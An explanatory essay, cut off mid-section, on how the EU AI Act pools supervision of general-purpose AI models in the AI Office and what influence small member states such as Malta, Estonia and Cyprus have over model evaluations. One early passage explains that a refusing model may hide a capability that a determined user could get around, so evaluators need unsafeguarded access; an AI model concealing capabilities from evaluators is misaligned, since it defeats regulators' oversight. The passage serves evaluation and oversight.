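# Small States in Pooled AI Supervision: Influence or Dependence

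## How the European Union pools the supervision of general-purpose AI models

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence through the AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member states. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the European Commission, the Union's executive, alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. It does so through a department called the AI Office. This is pooled supervision, in which several states leave oversight to a common body instead of each doing it alone. Member states advise the Office, vote on some of its procedural rules and lend it staff. It is an open question whether this gives a country like Malta or Estonia a real say or leaves it reliant on the judgements of others.

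The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Providers, the companies that develop models and put them on the EU market, have had legal duties since 2 August 2025. Nobody could enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to demand information, test models and impose fines began. As of early December 2026, the Commission has had these powers for four months. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference site on the Act.

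### Models and evaluations

The Act's definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page reproduces, covers any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Such a model is more a component than a product. A bank can build it into a customer-service chatbot and a hospital into its records system, and any flaw in the model then becomes part of both.

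Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, though providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind: cyberattacks, loss of human control over models, harmful manipulation, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material.

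A model evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its provider meets its legal duties. To find out whether a model could help an attacker break into a hospital's network, an evaluator has it attempt similar break-ins in a sealed environment, repeats them many times with different instructions and tools, and scores the results. Refusals are often hard to interpret, because a model that declines to help may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but also training to decline, which a determined user might get around. To tell which, the evaluator needs a version without the safeguards or access to the model's internal workings.

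In the Act, "evaluation" refers both to the tests that providers must run on their own models and to the tests that the AI Office may run on those models. The question here is how much influence a small state has over the Office's tests.

### Why a country of a million people can hardly do this alone

Cyprus has about a million inhabitants. To evaluate advanced models it would need specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biology, most of whom could earn more at the companies they would be testing. The think tank Pour Demain, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended a supervisory staff of at least 160 for the whole Union by 2030. Cyprus's share of those posts, by population, comes to about a third of one person. But the work does not shrink with the country, because a model tested for Cyprus is the same model as one tested for Germany.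 (Brussels is short of people too: Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff.)

Evaluating a model also takes computing power. An evaluator can use the provider's machines through an API, a connection over which software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Running the model independently requires a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a large stock of specialised chips. Long tests that run thousands of times are expensive either way.

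More money would not solve the problem of access. A Cypriot regulator can buy an ordinary account with a developer, as anyone can, but the account comes with the safeguards on and the model's internals hidden. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rulebook for evaluations, indicates what a serious test may require. The Commission can demand source code, weights, access to the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the test. National authorities have no such power over general-purpose models. Cyprus could ask a developer for voluntary access, but a developer with few customers there could refuse without risking much business. Without the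 pool, Cyprus would rely mostly on the developers' own test reports.

### The five bodies

The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. It has six units, one of them for AI safety, and the European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists among its tasks developing test methods and benchmarks, drafting codes of practice and investigating possible breaches. In law it is part of the Commission, and its decisions are the Commission's decisions. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compared a design inside the Commission with an arm's-length agency and a hybrid of the two, and preferred the hybrid. The choice of design matters to small states because EU agencies typically have a management board on which every member state has a seat, and the AI Office has no such board.

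The member states instead have the AI Board, an advisory body with one representative from each state. Representatives serve three-year terms, renewable once, and one of them chairs the Board. Under *Article 65* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Office attends without a vote, but it also provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Board's job under *Article 66*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, is to "advise and assist" the Commission and the member states. It discusses guidelines and draft rules, and it endorsed the code of practice that most directly spells out what model providers should do. The European Commission lists ten Board meetings between September 2024 and November 2026.

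The AI Committee votes on the Commission's draft implementing acts, the detailed binding rules that put the Act into practice. It is easily confused with the Board because national governments send people to both, and Novelli and colleagues, writing before the system was running, attributed the Committee's work to the Board. The Committee decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU population. The July 2026 rulebook on evaluations went through the Committee. It therefore helps set the general rules for evaluations but does not vote on whether the Office should test a particular model.

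The Scientific Panel provides scientific advice. Its 60 independent experts, whom the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists at most three nationals of any country, with one each from Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus and Estonia, and includes members from the United States, Canada and China. All serve in a personal capacity, so the Maltese member does not represent Malta. The Panel advises on test methods and can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk. Member states can also call on its experts, which *Recital 151* in the European Commission's text links to strengthening national capacities.

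National competent authorities, which each state designates to apply the Act at home, deal mainly with AI systems, meaning finished products. Each state needs at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before sale, and one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale and can impose fines. The deadline for naming them was 2 August 2025. Marcelin found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026, and too many were missing for small size alone to explain the gap. The AI Office now enforces some of the rules for finished products itself when the same company made both the product and its underlying model. Latvijas Banka, the central bank of a country of under two million people, describes the Office as enforcing the model rules and assisting national authorities, and the help does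 mostly go from the Office to those authorities.

### From a first suspicion to a fine

Suppose an Estonian company builds a product on a large American model and finds that the model helps users write malicious code, contrary to the provider's documentation.

1. The suspicion has to reach the AI Office. The company can complain directly, because the Act gives that right to downstream providers, firms that build on somebody else's model. Estonia's market surveillance authority can ask the Commission to step in where its own work requires it. The Scientific Panel can issue a qualified alert if a majority of its members agree, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The Office can also act on its own monitoring or on a tip from a whistleblower.
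2. The Office asks questions. It may open with what the Act terms a structured dialogue. The Commission can then demand documents and information under *Article 91* in the European Commission's text, with fines for incorrect or misleading answers.
3. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the worry is a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* in the European Commission's text allows this only "after consulting the Board". The Commission sets out in a decision what access it wants and by when, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests.
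4. The Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an urgent case it can keep the model off the market provisionally, on a first-sight finding of a breach.
5. To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply in writing. The ceiling is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

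The Commission makes the decisions at every step. Estonia as a state takes part in the first step, through its market surveillance authority, and in the third, as one of 27 member states represented on the Board. After a qualified alert, *Article 90* of the Act also obliges the Office to inform the Board of the measures it takes.

### Voice and dependence

A small state has a small population and a small administration relative to the others in the pool. In the EU, that means roughly the members with under six million inhabitants. Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus and Estonia are the clearest cases. Denmark is almost exactly at the threshold, but its administration can do much more than Malta's. The threshold would be different in a pool that included Nigeria or Indonesia.

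Voice is a state's ability to change what the common body examines, how it does so, or what follows. A seat gives a state only the opportunity for voice, and the state has none if its representative attends every meeting but never changes a decision.

Dependence is reliance on another's judgement or capacity that a state can neither check nor replace without undue hardship. Every government relies on outsiders for something, but a ministry that buys its weather forecasts abroad and could switch supplier next year is not dependent in this sense. A small state in the AI pool could become dependent on the Commission, and also on larger member states if the Commission turns out to rely on their experts and laboratories.

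Four questions help to tell how a given state is faring.

1. Can it change which model the common body examines, or how? The best evidence would be a traceable case, such as a request from a national authority that led to an evaluation, or a test that the Office altered after an objection.
2. Does it see the evidence? There is a long way between the raw results of a test and a two-page summary of them, and a state that gets only the summary has little to argue with.
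3. Could it check the result, or replace it? The means need not be its own. A university laboratory or a partner country might do, provided the developer or the Commission gives that partner enough access.
4. What does taking part cost it? An official in a Brussels meeting room is missing from the office at home. In a ministry with three AI specialists that is a third of the expertise.

A state can gain a say in AI supervision and become more dependent at the same time, as Cyprus has done. Before the Act, Cyprus had no say in how anyone tested an advanced model. It now has a seat on a body that the Office must consult and a vote on the rules of procedure. But it also depends more on Brussels, because it has less reason to train its own evaluators and its authorities will work from the Office's findings when they deal with products built on advanced models.

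According to Novelli and colleagues, the more administrative capacity the EU has, the stronger its pull on the corresponding national bodies, and officials end up with double roles, employed in a national ministry while working in a European network. Such an official can carry Cypriot concerns to Brussels, and will probably bring Brussels' working assumptions back to Nicosia.

A small say in a competent evaluation may still well be worth more to Cyprus than full control over an evaluation it could never run. But states can benefit unequally from pooling. A state that employs nobody able to read test logs could not check the result even if the Office gave it every log.

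## What theories of small states predict and what studies of their influence find

Political scientists disagree about whether a small country like Cyprus gains or loses influence when it hands a task to a common body. Some expect it to gain, because a body with written rules has to treat Cyprus and Germany alike. Others expect it to lose, because it will come to need the body much more than the body needs it. The supervision of AI models is too new to show who is right, but researchers have studied how small states fare in other areas of EU policy for about twenty years.

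### Four theories of what pooling does

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave it or complain, which he called "voice". Complaints work better when the people in charge believe that the complainer might leave. Malta cannot leave the EU's supervision of AI models without leaving the EU, and nobody in Brussels would believe that threat. France has no formal way out either, but a large state with its own evaluators and its own arrangements with developers can go on testing models whatever the AI Office does. So if Hirschman is right, the states that could manage without the Office should get more of what they ask from it. Panke (2008), in *The Influence of Small States in the EU*, similarly argues that small states lose more when EU bargaining fails because they have fewer options for acting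 alone or with outsiders.

Hirschman also saw that an easy exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, and he thought this was partly because the customers most likely to complain had moved their goods to the road. If large states build good laboratories of their own, they may stop caring about the quality of the AI Office's tests. Small states would then have a worse evaluator and fewer allies to complain with.

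The political scientist Baldur Thorhallsson developed shelter theory largely from the case of Iceland. It starts from the vulnerability of small states, which he says "need external shelter in order to survive and prosper" (quoted in Högenauer and Mišík, *Small States in EU Policy-Making*, 2024). A larger state or an international organisation can provide shelter by making a crisis less likely or by helping during and after one. In return, the small state gives up some autonomy. On this view, Cyprus may have gained more than it gave up even if it never changes a single evaluation. The theory is hard to refute, because a defender can say that almost any loss of autonomy was worth the protection. But two of its predictions could turn out false: small states should want the common body to be strong, even if that reduces their own powers, and the shelter should protect them when a crisis comes.

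Institutionalists argue that rules protect small states. When states bargain freely, the strong ones mostly get their way. Fixed procedures, a secretariat that may not take orders from any government, and a court that binds everyone make it harder for a large state to impose its will. Bunse, Magnette and Nicolaïdis (2005), in *Is the Commission the Small Member States’ Best Friend?*, describe the EU's original design in these terms. They expect rules to reduce the effect of power differences on outcomes, not to abolish those differences. If they are right, the gap in influence between large and small states should be narrower where a written procedure applies than where officials settle matters informally.

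Resource dependence is the idea, from the study of organisations, that an organisation tends to come under the power of another when it needs something the other has, such as money or information. Lundgren, Tallberg and Wasserfallen (2023), in *Differentiated influence by supranational institutions*, apply this to states and international secretariats. A secretariat can offer expert information, policy ideas and political support, and a state that cannot get these elsewhere has more reason to go along with the secretariat. They predict that the Commission will shift a state's position further when the state is more exposed to the problem, when other states seek it out less as an ally, and when it cares less about the issue. AI evaluation looks close to a pure case of resource dependence, because the AI Office can produce test results that Cyprus cannot.

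Institutionalists and resource-dependence theorists could both be right about the Commission, because it might restrain France and also control Cyprus's decisions.

### Whether the Commission takes their side

Officials in Brussels have long said that large states prefer the Council, where governments negotiate, and that small states look to the Commission. Bunse and colleagues tested this with more than 30 interviews, most of them in February and March 2005, with Commission officials and officials from small states. They concentrated on four countries chosen for their differences, Belgium, Greece, Finland and Hungary, and looked mostly at single-market law. They counted every member except the six largest as small, but of these four countries only Finland would fall under the threshold of six million people.

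When officials discussed the EU's institutions in general, those from small states valued the Commission highly. A Finnish official said that without a strong Commission, "we are completely in the hands of France and Germany". On particular laws, however, the Commission did not favour small states. It could hardly have favoured them as a group, because they disagreed. Finland wanted lighter regulation, while Belgium wanted to keep strict consumer protection. The Commission also needed a majority in the Council, so it tended to consult the large states first. One Commission official said that it had too few staff to take care of the small ones.

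Bunse and colleagues found four conditions under which the Commission was likely to listen to a small state:

- the state had at least one or two large states on its side;
- it acted before the Commission formally presented its proposal;
- it had good contacts inside the Commission;
- it knew something about the subject that the Commission did not.

Belgium protected its consumer law with the backing of France and Italy, despite the Commission's initial resistance. Greece won protection for the name "feta" against Denmark, France and Germany, partly by producing a major study of how people use the word. Finland and Sweden persuaded the Commission to let their people keep eating Baltic herring that exceeded the EU's dioxin limits by arguing that they took in less dioxin from milk and meat.

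Greece knows more about feta than anyone in Brussels does. No small state has a similar advantage in knowledge of an AI model built in California, except possibly in how the model behaves in that state's own language. Estonians are better placed than anyone else to test a model in Estonian, as the Maltese are in Maltese.

Interviews record what officials believe, and officials whose job is lobbying have reasons to think that lobbying works. But Commission officials are not supposed to think in terms of large and small states, so when they admit to paying more attention to the large ones, they are probably telling the truth.

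Bunse and colleagues' evidence on enforcement is much weaker, because they seem to have mistaken suits against the Commission for suits by it. They report that in 2005 the Commission had nine pending court cases against large states and three against small ones, and they take this as a sign that it does not spare the powerful. But the case numbers they list are from the EU's lower court, and the Commission sues member states in the Court of Justice. One of the cases, T-178/05, is the United Kingdom's suit against the Commission over emission allowances. The list seems to show that large states sued the Commission more often than small states did, which should not reassure small states.

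### Effort and expertise

Some small states try much harder than others to make up for their size. Between October 2007 and April 2008, Panke sent 298 questionnaires to ministries and Brussels missions of the 19 states with below-average voting weight in the Council, and 31 per cent came back. She asked about six methods: coordinating with neighbours, partnering with a large state, keeping in touch with the Commission, concentrating on a few issues, acting as an honest broker, and using the Council's rotating presidency. She rated each state's use of each method from one to three, so total scores could range from 6 to 18.

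Denmark scored highest, with 16, followed by Luxembourg with 15. Estonia and Malta scored 10, Cyprus 8 and Bulgaria 7. Size cannot explain why Luxembourg scored higher than Cyprus, because Luxembourg has fewer people. Experience probably explains part of the gap, since Luxembourg helped to found the EU and Cyprus joined in 2004. Older members were generally more active, although Greece, a member since 1981, scored only 9.

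Small states also concentrated on about three issues at a time, while large states concentrated on about five. This saves scarce staff but leaves most subjects with little attention. If evaluating AI models is not one of Cyprus's three issues, its seat on the AI Board may bring it little benefit.

Panke measured how active governments were and left their success to later work. A government could be very active because it keeps losing. Her scores also come from officials describing their own governments, and some national averages are based on as few as four questionnaires.

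Several chapters in Högenauer and Mišík's volume examine what small states' efforts to gain influence achieve. Boyka Stefanova studied three disputes in which Central and Eastern European states used vetoes, over the EU budget, North Macedonia's accession and the distribution of migrants. The vetoes did not get the governments what they wanted. Other members bypassed them with minor concessions and became more supportive of majority voting. Small states did little better on security cooperation. Béranger Dominici, Olivier Lewis and Sebastian Steingass studied a defence cooperation scheme and the 2019 reform of Frontex, the EU's border agency. Large states backed both, and small states could do little more than react, though the EU did help their governments make the case for the changes to voters.

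Estonia is the most encouraging case. In 2007 cyberattacks knocked 58 Estonian websites offline, including those of the government, banks and newspapers. Xinchuchu Gao's chapter describes how Estonia then published a national strategy in 2008, pressed the EU and NATO to take cyberattacks seriously, and helped to start NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. It competed with France to host a new EU IT agency, and set aside about €17 million for the agency's headquarters and support team. When Estonia chaired the Council in 2017, it made digital policy its main theme. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, said that the EU depended on Estonia's cybersecurity know-how.

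A small state should be able to gain influence in AI evaluation as Estonia did in cybersecurity, since testing a model for dangerous hacking skills takes some of the same expertise as defending a network. But Gao shows more about Estonia's effort than about its effect. Part of the evidence for influence is that the EU's later cybersecurity strategy stresses resilience, as Estonia's guidelines had done, but the EU might well have done this anyway. Estonia is also the obvious country to study because it did so well. Its case can show how a small state might gain influence through expertise, but to know how often this works, we would also need to look at states that invested in a speciality and gained no influence.

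Högenauer and Mišík conclude that small states can shape EU policy but risk becoming "policy-takers" when they have neither expertise nor a coalition. Bunse and colleagues heard something similar nearly twenty years earlier.

### Which states give way to the Commission

Lundgren and colleagues tried to measure influence from outcomes rather than from participants' own assessments. They took 35 disputed issues from the negotiations over reforming the euro between 2010 and 2015, and placed the states' positions, the Commission's position and the final outcome for each issue on a scale from 0 to 100. They then estimated what the states would have agreed without the Commission, using the states' median position where the rules required unanimity and the median weighted by voting power where a qualified majority was enough.

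The Commission's influence on an issue is the distance by which it pulled the outcome towards itself:

influence = |position − baseline| − |position − outcome|

Suppose three states want 0, 50 and 100, so the baseline is 50. The Commission wants 90 and the outcome is 70. The Commission's position is 40 points from the baseline and 20 from the outcome, so its influence is 20. The position of the state that wanted 0 is 50 points from the baseline and 70 from the outcome, so its influence is −20. Lundgren and colleagues measure how far the Commission prevailed over a state by subtracting the state's influence from the Commission's, which gives 40 for the state that wanted 0. The result for the state that wanted 100 is zero, because its influence is also 20.

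On average, the Commission had more influence over the euro reforms than any state, and Germany came second. Lithuania, Denmark, Bulgaria and Greece were among the states that conceded the most. The main analysis supported all three predictions: the Commission moved states further when they were more exposed to the problem, less sought after as allies, or less concerned about the issue. The result on exposure was the least robust and did not hold in every check. Lundgren and colleagues could not test exposure in a second dataset, which covered 363 disputed issues from ordinary EU lawmaking between 1999 and 2019, but the other two results held there.

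None of the effects is enormous. On a scale with a maximum of 200, moving from the bottom to the top quarter of states by popularity as an ally lowered the Commission's influence by about 3 points. Comparable shifts in exposure and concern changed it by 9.5 and 8 points, respectively.

The Commission's influence did not seem to come from the backing of large states. In the euro negotiations, siding with Germany or France made no clear difference to its influence over the other states, and in ordinary lawmaking it had less influence when it sided with them. This is evidence against the suspicion that small states that depend on the Commission are really depending on Germany and France. They could still be doing so in AI supervision, where large states could supply the experts and laboratories the Commission relies on.

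The main models do not include population, so these results are about dependence and not directly about size. A small state that others want as an ally, and that cares strongly about the issue, should be able to hold its position. Denmark was the most active state in Panke's survey, yet it was one of those that yielded most to the Commission over the euro. This may be because Denmark does not use the euro and had less reason to fight. A simpler conclusion is that a state's activity is a poor guide to its influence.

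### Luck, agreement and power

Many studies measure influence by bargaining success, meaning how close the outcome came to what a state wanted. But a state can get what it wants through luck, as the philosopher Brian Barry pointed out. In the example above, if the outcome had been 50, the state that wanted 50 would have had a perfect score even if it had done nothing. Moderate states look powerful on this measure because compromises tend to end up in the middle. The choice of measure can therefore change the ranking. Lundgren also worked on an earlier study of the euro negotiations, which used bargaining success and found that Germany was not particularly influential. The newer method ranked Germany above every other state.

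The newer method also has problems. A state whose position matches the baseline can never score above zero. If Estonia wants the middle option, for example, working hard to stop the other states from drifting away from it cannot raise Estonia's score.

A worse problem for studying dependence is that the data on the euro negotiations record positions at the final bargaining stage. If Cyprus has no analysts of its own and adopts the view in the Commission's briefing before the talks begin, the two will want the same thing and get the same result, so the Commission's measured influence over Cyprus will be zero. The measure therefore can't distinguish complete dependence from agreement. Such dependence is plausible, since a Hungarian official told Bunse and colleagues that "the Commission writes reports on everything and we often rely on its assessments".

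Researchers can instead follow single decisions closely, establishing what a state wanted before it saw the Commission's draft, when it objected, what changed afterwards, and whether anyone else had asked for the same change. This is the best way to tell influence from luck, but it takes a long time, works only for a few cases, and requires papers that governments seldom publish.

### Whether small states are losing ground

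The Economist's Charlemagne column argues in *The outsize influence of small states is fading in the EU* (2025) that even if small states have done well out of the EU so far, they may not continue to. The column is dated March 2025 but discusses events from November 2023. It attributes small states' influence to their number, their vetoes and guaranteed appointments, and their frequent success in winning top jobs as compromise candidates. Fifteen members had under ten million people each and together made up 14 per cent of the EU's population. But an EU of 36 members could hardly give each one a veto and a commissioner. Looser limits on state subsidies have also favoured France and Germany, which can afford to pay them.

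However, Dempsey (2024), in *How Small Member States Shape EU Narratives*, argues that the Baltic and Central European states drove the EU's response to Russia's war on Ukraine. Ehin (2025), in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, modelled Council votes under three enlargement scenarios and four voting rules, and found that enlargement would shift influence towards small states. She calculated which coalitions could pass or block a decision but did not estimate which would form. The column is mainly about what existing members might demand before admitting new ones, so small states could gain weight in Council votes and still lose vetoes and commissioners.

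Large states can also bypass the EU's institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that smaller groups of countries can act when the 27 member states cannot agree, as in negotiations over a peace plan for Ukraine, and that this favours the countries with the strongest armed forces. States with strong AI laboratories could do something similar in AI supervision.

For AI supervision, the loss of vetoes matters less than the column suggests, because small states have no veto there. The point about subsidies matters more, because if public money for computing and research goes mainly to large states, the people able to evaluate a model will gather there too.

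### What to look for in AI supervision

The theories lead to different expectations about the AI Office and the states that depend on it.

1. If Hirschman is right, a state that has its own evaluators, or a partner willing to test models for it, will get the Office to change its plans more often than a state with neither. If Malta's requests fare as well as those of France, the argument about exit does not apply here.
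2. If shelter theory is right, small states will support more money and power for the Office even when this shrinks their own role. The Office will also protect them in a crisis, for example when a developer withholds a model or releases a dangerous one. If Brussels cannot get access to a model itself, small states have given up autonomy for a leaky roof.
3. If the institutionalists are right, large and small states will be most nearly equal where the law fixes a procedure, such as the duty to consult the AI Board before an evaluation. The gap will be wider in informal contacts. The Office should also be as strict with Mistral, a French company, as with a developer that has no large member state behind it.
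4. If resource dependence is right, states without experts will object less often and give up sooner, whatever their size. Estonia, with its specialists, should hold out longer than a larger country that has none. A record of unanimous agreement would not settle the matter, since it could mean that everyone was content or that few were able to judge. It would help to know what each government thought before it saw the Commission's draft.
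5. If the interviews of 2005 are still a good guide, small states will succeed early, on narrow technical points, and with a large state beside them. A group made up only of small states that overturned a settled Commission plan would be a real surprise.

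## What the law lets a small member state decide

If fixed rules protect small states, as institutionalists believe, then Malta and Estonia should do fairly well under the AI Act, which has many such rules. A member state can ask for an evaluation of a general-purpose AI model, comment on one that the AI Office is planning, and vote on the general rules for all evaluations. But neither Germany nor Malta, nor any other member state, can order an evaluation or stop one.

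### Asking for an evaluation

In the earlier example, an Estonian company finds that its American model is helping users write malicious code. Estonia's market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to act, but the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 88* page allows this only where it is "necessary and proportionate to assist with the fulfilment of their tasks". So Estonia needs a case of its own, such as an investigation of a product on sale in Tallinn. A general worry about the model would probably not be enough. Article 88 also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not require one.

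Estonia has stronger rights when it complains about a finished product. If the developer has built its own chatbot on the model, the AI Office generally supervises the chatbot too, and the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 75* page applies. Estonia's authority sends the Office a request that names the company, describes the facts and explains which provisions the company seems to have broken. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, with reasons if it decides not to act. If it acts, it must keep Estonia informed of major developments and the outcome, except for confidential information.

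In July 2026, lawmakers gave national authorities these rights for products but no equivalent for models. An authority worried about a model would therefore do well to complain about the product as well. This may not get the model tested, since the Office can investigate a chatbot without evaluating the model it runs on.

A general-purpose chatbot can be put to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. When national authorities have good reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, Article 75 also requires them to work with the Office to evaluate it and to inform the AI Board.

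An authority may also be unable to finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying model. It can then ask the Office to enforce access, and the Office has 30 days to provide whatever it considers relevant. Estonia may disagree about what is relevant, but it will have trouble challenging the Office's choice without seeing the documents left out. Neither procedure will be much use before 2 December 2027, when the main rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

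Only the Scientific Panel can issue a qualified alert. Under Article 90, the Commission must inform the Board before it acts on one. The Board can send the Commission an opinion on the alert and receive opinions from individual member states, according to the text of Article 66 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Malta can therefore argue for or against a full evaluation. If Malta has its own evidence of danger, it must either persuade the Panel's experts to issue an alert or make a request under Article 88, as Estonia did.

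### Before, during and after the tests

Article 92 does not specify what the Board must see when the Office consults it about a planned evaluation, how long the Board has to respond, or what happens if it objects. The Office could test a model over the objections of all 27 member states or decline a test that all of them requested.

The duty to consult still has some force, because EU courts can annul a decision if the institution skipped a consultation the law requires. A member state can bring such a case without showing that the decision affects it, though in practice the developer would probably sue first. A state that wanted an evaluation and did not get one would have a much weaker case, because Article 92 makes evaluations optional.

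After the Office consults the Board, the member states have no further formal part in the testing. Articles 2 to 4 of the rulebook the European Commission adopted in July 2026 cover access to the model and the choice of outside experts, and give national authorities no role.

The developer has more rights here than any government does. It can, for example, object with reasons to an expert it considers too close to a competitor. If the Estonian company's original complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing them. Article 6 of the rulebook gives no such right to national authorities, including Estonia's.

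A small state's best way to take part in testing advanced AI models may be through its universities. The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, choose experts from a standing list after an open call, or buy the work through public procurement. A laboratory in Tartu could apply, and the Commission would look at its security and at any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The laboratory would work for the Commission under a duty of confidentiality, so it could not pass the results to the Estonian government. But its researchers would learn how to test an advanced model, which may be more useful to Estonia in the long run than one set of results.

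Governments also have few rights to information afterwards. Article 92 does not require the Office to show the Board what it found. If the Commission fines the developer, it informs the Board "as appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The rulebook's article on emergency bans does not mention warning national authorities. By contrast, the Office must notify a country's authority before banning a product it supervises from that country's market.

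The Office may well share much more than the law requires, but a state that depends on its goodwill for evidence is in a poor position to criticise it.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved to Brussels

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It gave the AI Office sole charge of many products built on general-purpose models.

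The original Act gave the Office power over products whose maker also developed the model. The amended Article 75 makes that power explicitly exclusive and extends it to products whose maker and model developer belong to the same corporate group. The power also covers AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million users in the EU). The exceptions include medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, and systems used in the administration of justice.

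As a result, Estonia's authority no longer supervises OpenAI as the provider of ChatGPT, and it would not supervise a chatbot that Meta builds into Facebook. It still supervises an Estonian firm that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model. It also supervises most organisations that use such products in Estonia, because the Office has exclusive power over users only when they belong to the provider's group.

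National authorities received some rights in exchange, such as the four-month reply and the warning before a ban. Several other rights go only to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. That country's authority gets reports of serious incidents, copies of the Office's demands for information, and notice of inspections. Ireland, with fewer than six million people, will see much of this material because several of the big American developers run their European business from Dublin. Malta and Cyprus will see little of it. Among small states, a company's choice of headquarters may matter more than population.

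National authorities must also help the Office with inspections, and the Office can ask them to investigate on its behalf. If an inspection needs a judge's permission, a national judge may check that it is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the investigation is necessary. The Office can also bring in experts and investigators from national authorities if those authorities agree, and it must share the resulting information with the authorities concerned. This gives a small state with one or two good specialists a way to learn from the Office's work, although the arrangement applies only to products.

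The transfer probably took little power from most small states, since an authority with three AI specialists was never likely to investigate OpenAI on its own. The loss of practice may matter more. A large administration will still have plenty of other difficult cases to learn from, but a small one that never investigates an advanced chatbot will find it harder to judge the Office's evaluation of the underlying model.

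The Omnibus also changed how codes of practice get approved, including the code that tells model providers in detail what to do. Under the original Act, the AI Office and the Board assessed the codes together, and the Commission could make a code valid across the EU through an implementing act, which needed a vote in the AI Committee. Now the Commission assesses the codes alone, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and member states of every size have lost their binding vote. Lawmakers reasoned that the codes have limited legal effect, so a binding act was not strictly necessary. "Utmost account" normally means that the Commission should have good reasons for departing from the Board's opinion, but it can still depart from it.

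Other changes concern money. The Office must now receive "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process. A state that calls on the Scientific Panel's experts may have to pay them at the same rate as the Commission does, which would be a heavier burden for Malta than for France.

### How the AI Board takes decisions

The European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted rules of procedure that treat all member states alike. The rules were later disputed, and new ones followed in 2026, but the Board developed its working habits under the 2024 version.

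Each state had one vote. The Board tried to reach consensus, but any member could demand a formal vote, and a proposal then needed a simple majority of all members, or 14 of 27. A Maltese official who missed a meeting with a formal vote therefore counted in effect as a no. In written votes, silence counted as agreement, and the deadline could be as short as five working days. Only a majority of the Board could stop a written vote and force a meeting.

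These rules did not prevent the Office and the chair from using a written vote for the Board's opinion on a planned evaluation. If 14 busy ministries had not replied, the Board would have approved a document that most of its members might not have read.

Members normally received papers seven days before a meeting, or three days in urgent cases if the chair agreed. Seven days is very little time for a government that needs to find an outside expert, explain the technical issue and agree on a position, especially since the papers may be confidential. Germany, by contrast, can give the file to a specialist already on its staff.

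The AI Office drafted the agenda in consultation with the chair. Any state could suggest an item, and if three states made a reasoned request, the Office "should" add it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could therefore make such a request without a large state. The word "should" did not oblige the Office to add the item, but the Board adopted the agenda at the start of each meeting and could change it then. A majority could also make the Office convene a meeting.

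The AI Office chaired the sub-groups where much of the detailed work took place, though members could elect a co-chair from among themselves. The Office also proposed the sub-groups' terms of reference and drafted the minutes. This gave it considerable control over what members discussed and in what form. Governments normally paid their own travel costs, and the Office could limit each delegation to two people at in-person meetings.

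Small states have one strong protection. Changing the rules of procedure takes a two-thirds majority, or 18 states, so any ten states can prevent a change. The EU has 12 members with about six million people or fewer, counting Denmark, which is enough to block a change without the larger states.

A state's population does not affect the weight of its vote on the Board. The 12 small states need only Bulgaria and Austria to reach 14 votes. Together these 14 states have about 53 million people, or 12 per cent of the EU's population, which was 452 million at the start of 2026 according to Euronews' *Where is the EU's population growing the most* (2026). They could adopt a non-binding opinion against the wishes of Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and eight other states.

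### Voting on the rules for evaluations

The AI Committee has more power over a narrower field. Its qualified majority requires at least 15 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany has 83.5 million people (The Portugal News, 2026), or 18.5 per cent of that population. Estonia has 1.36 million (Statistics Estonia, *Estonia’s population decreased by 7,041 according to preliminary data*, 2026), or 0.3 per cent.

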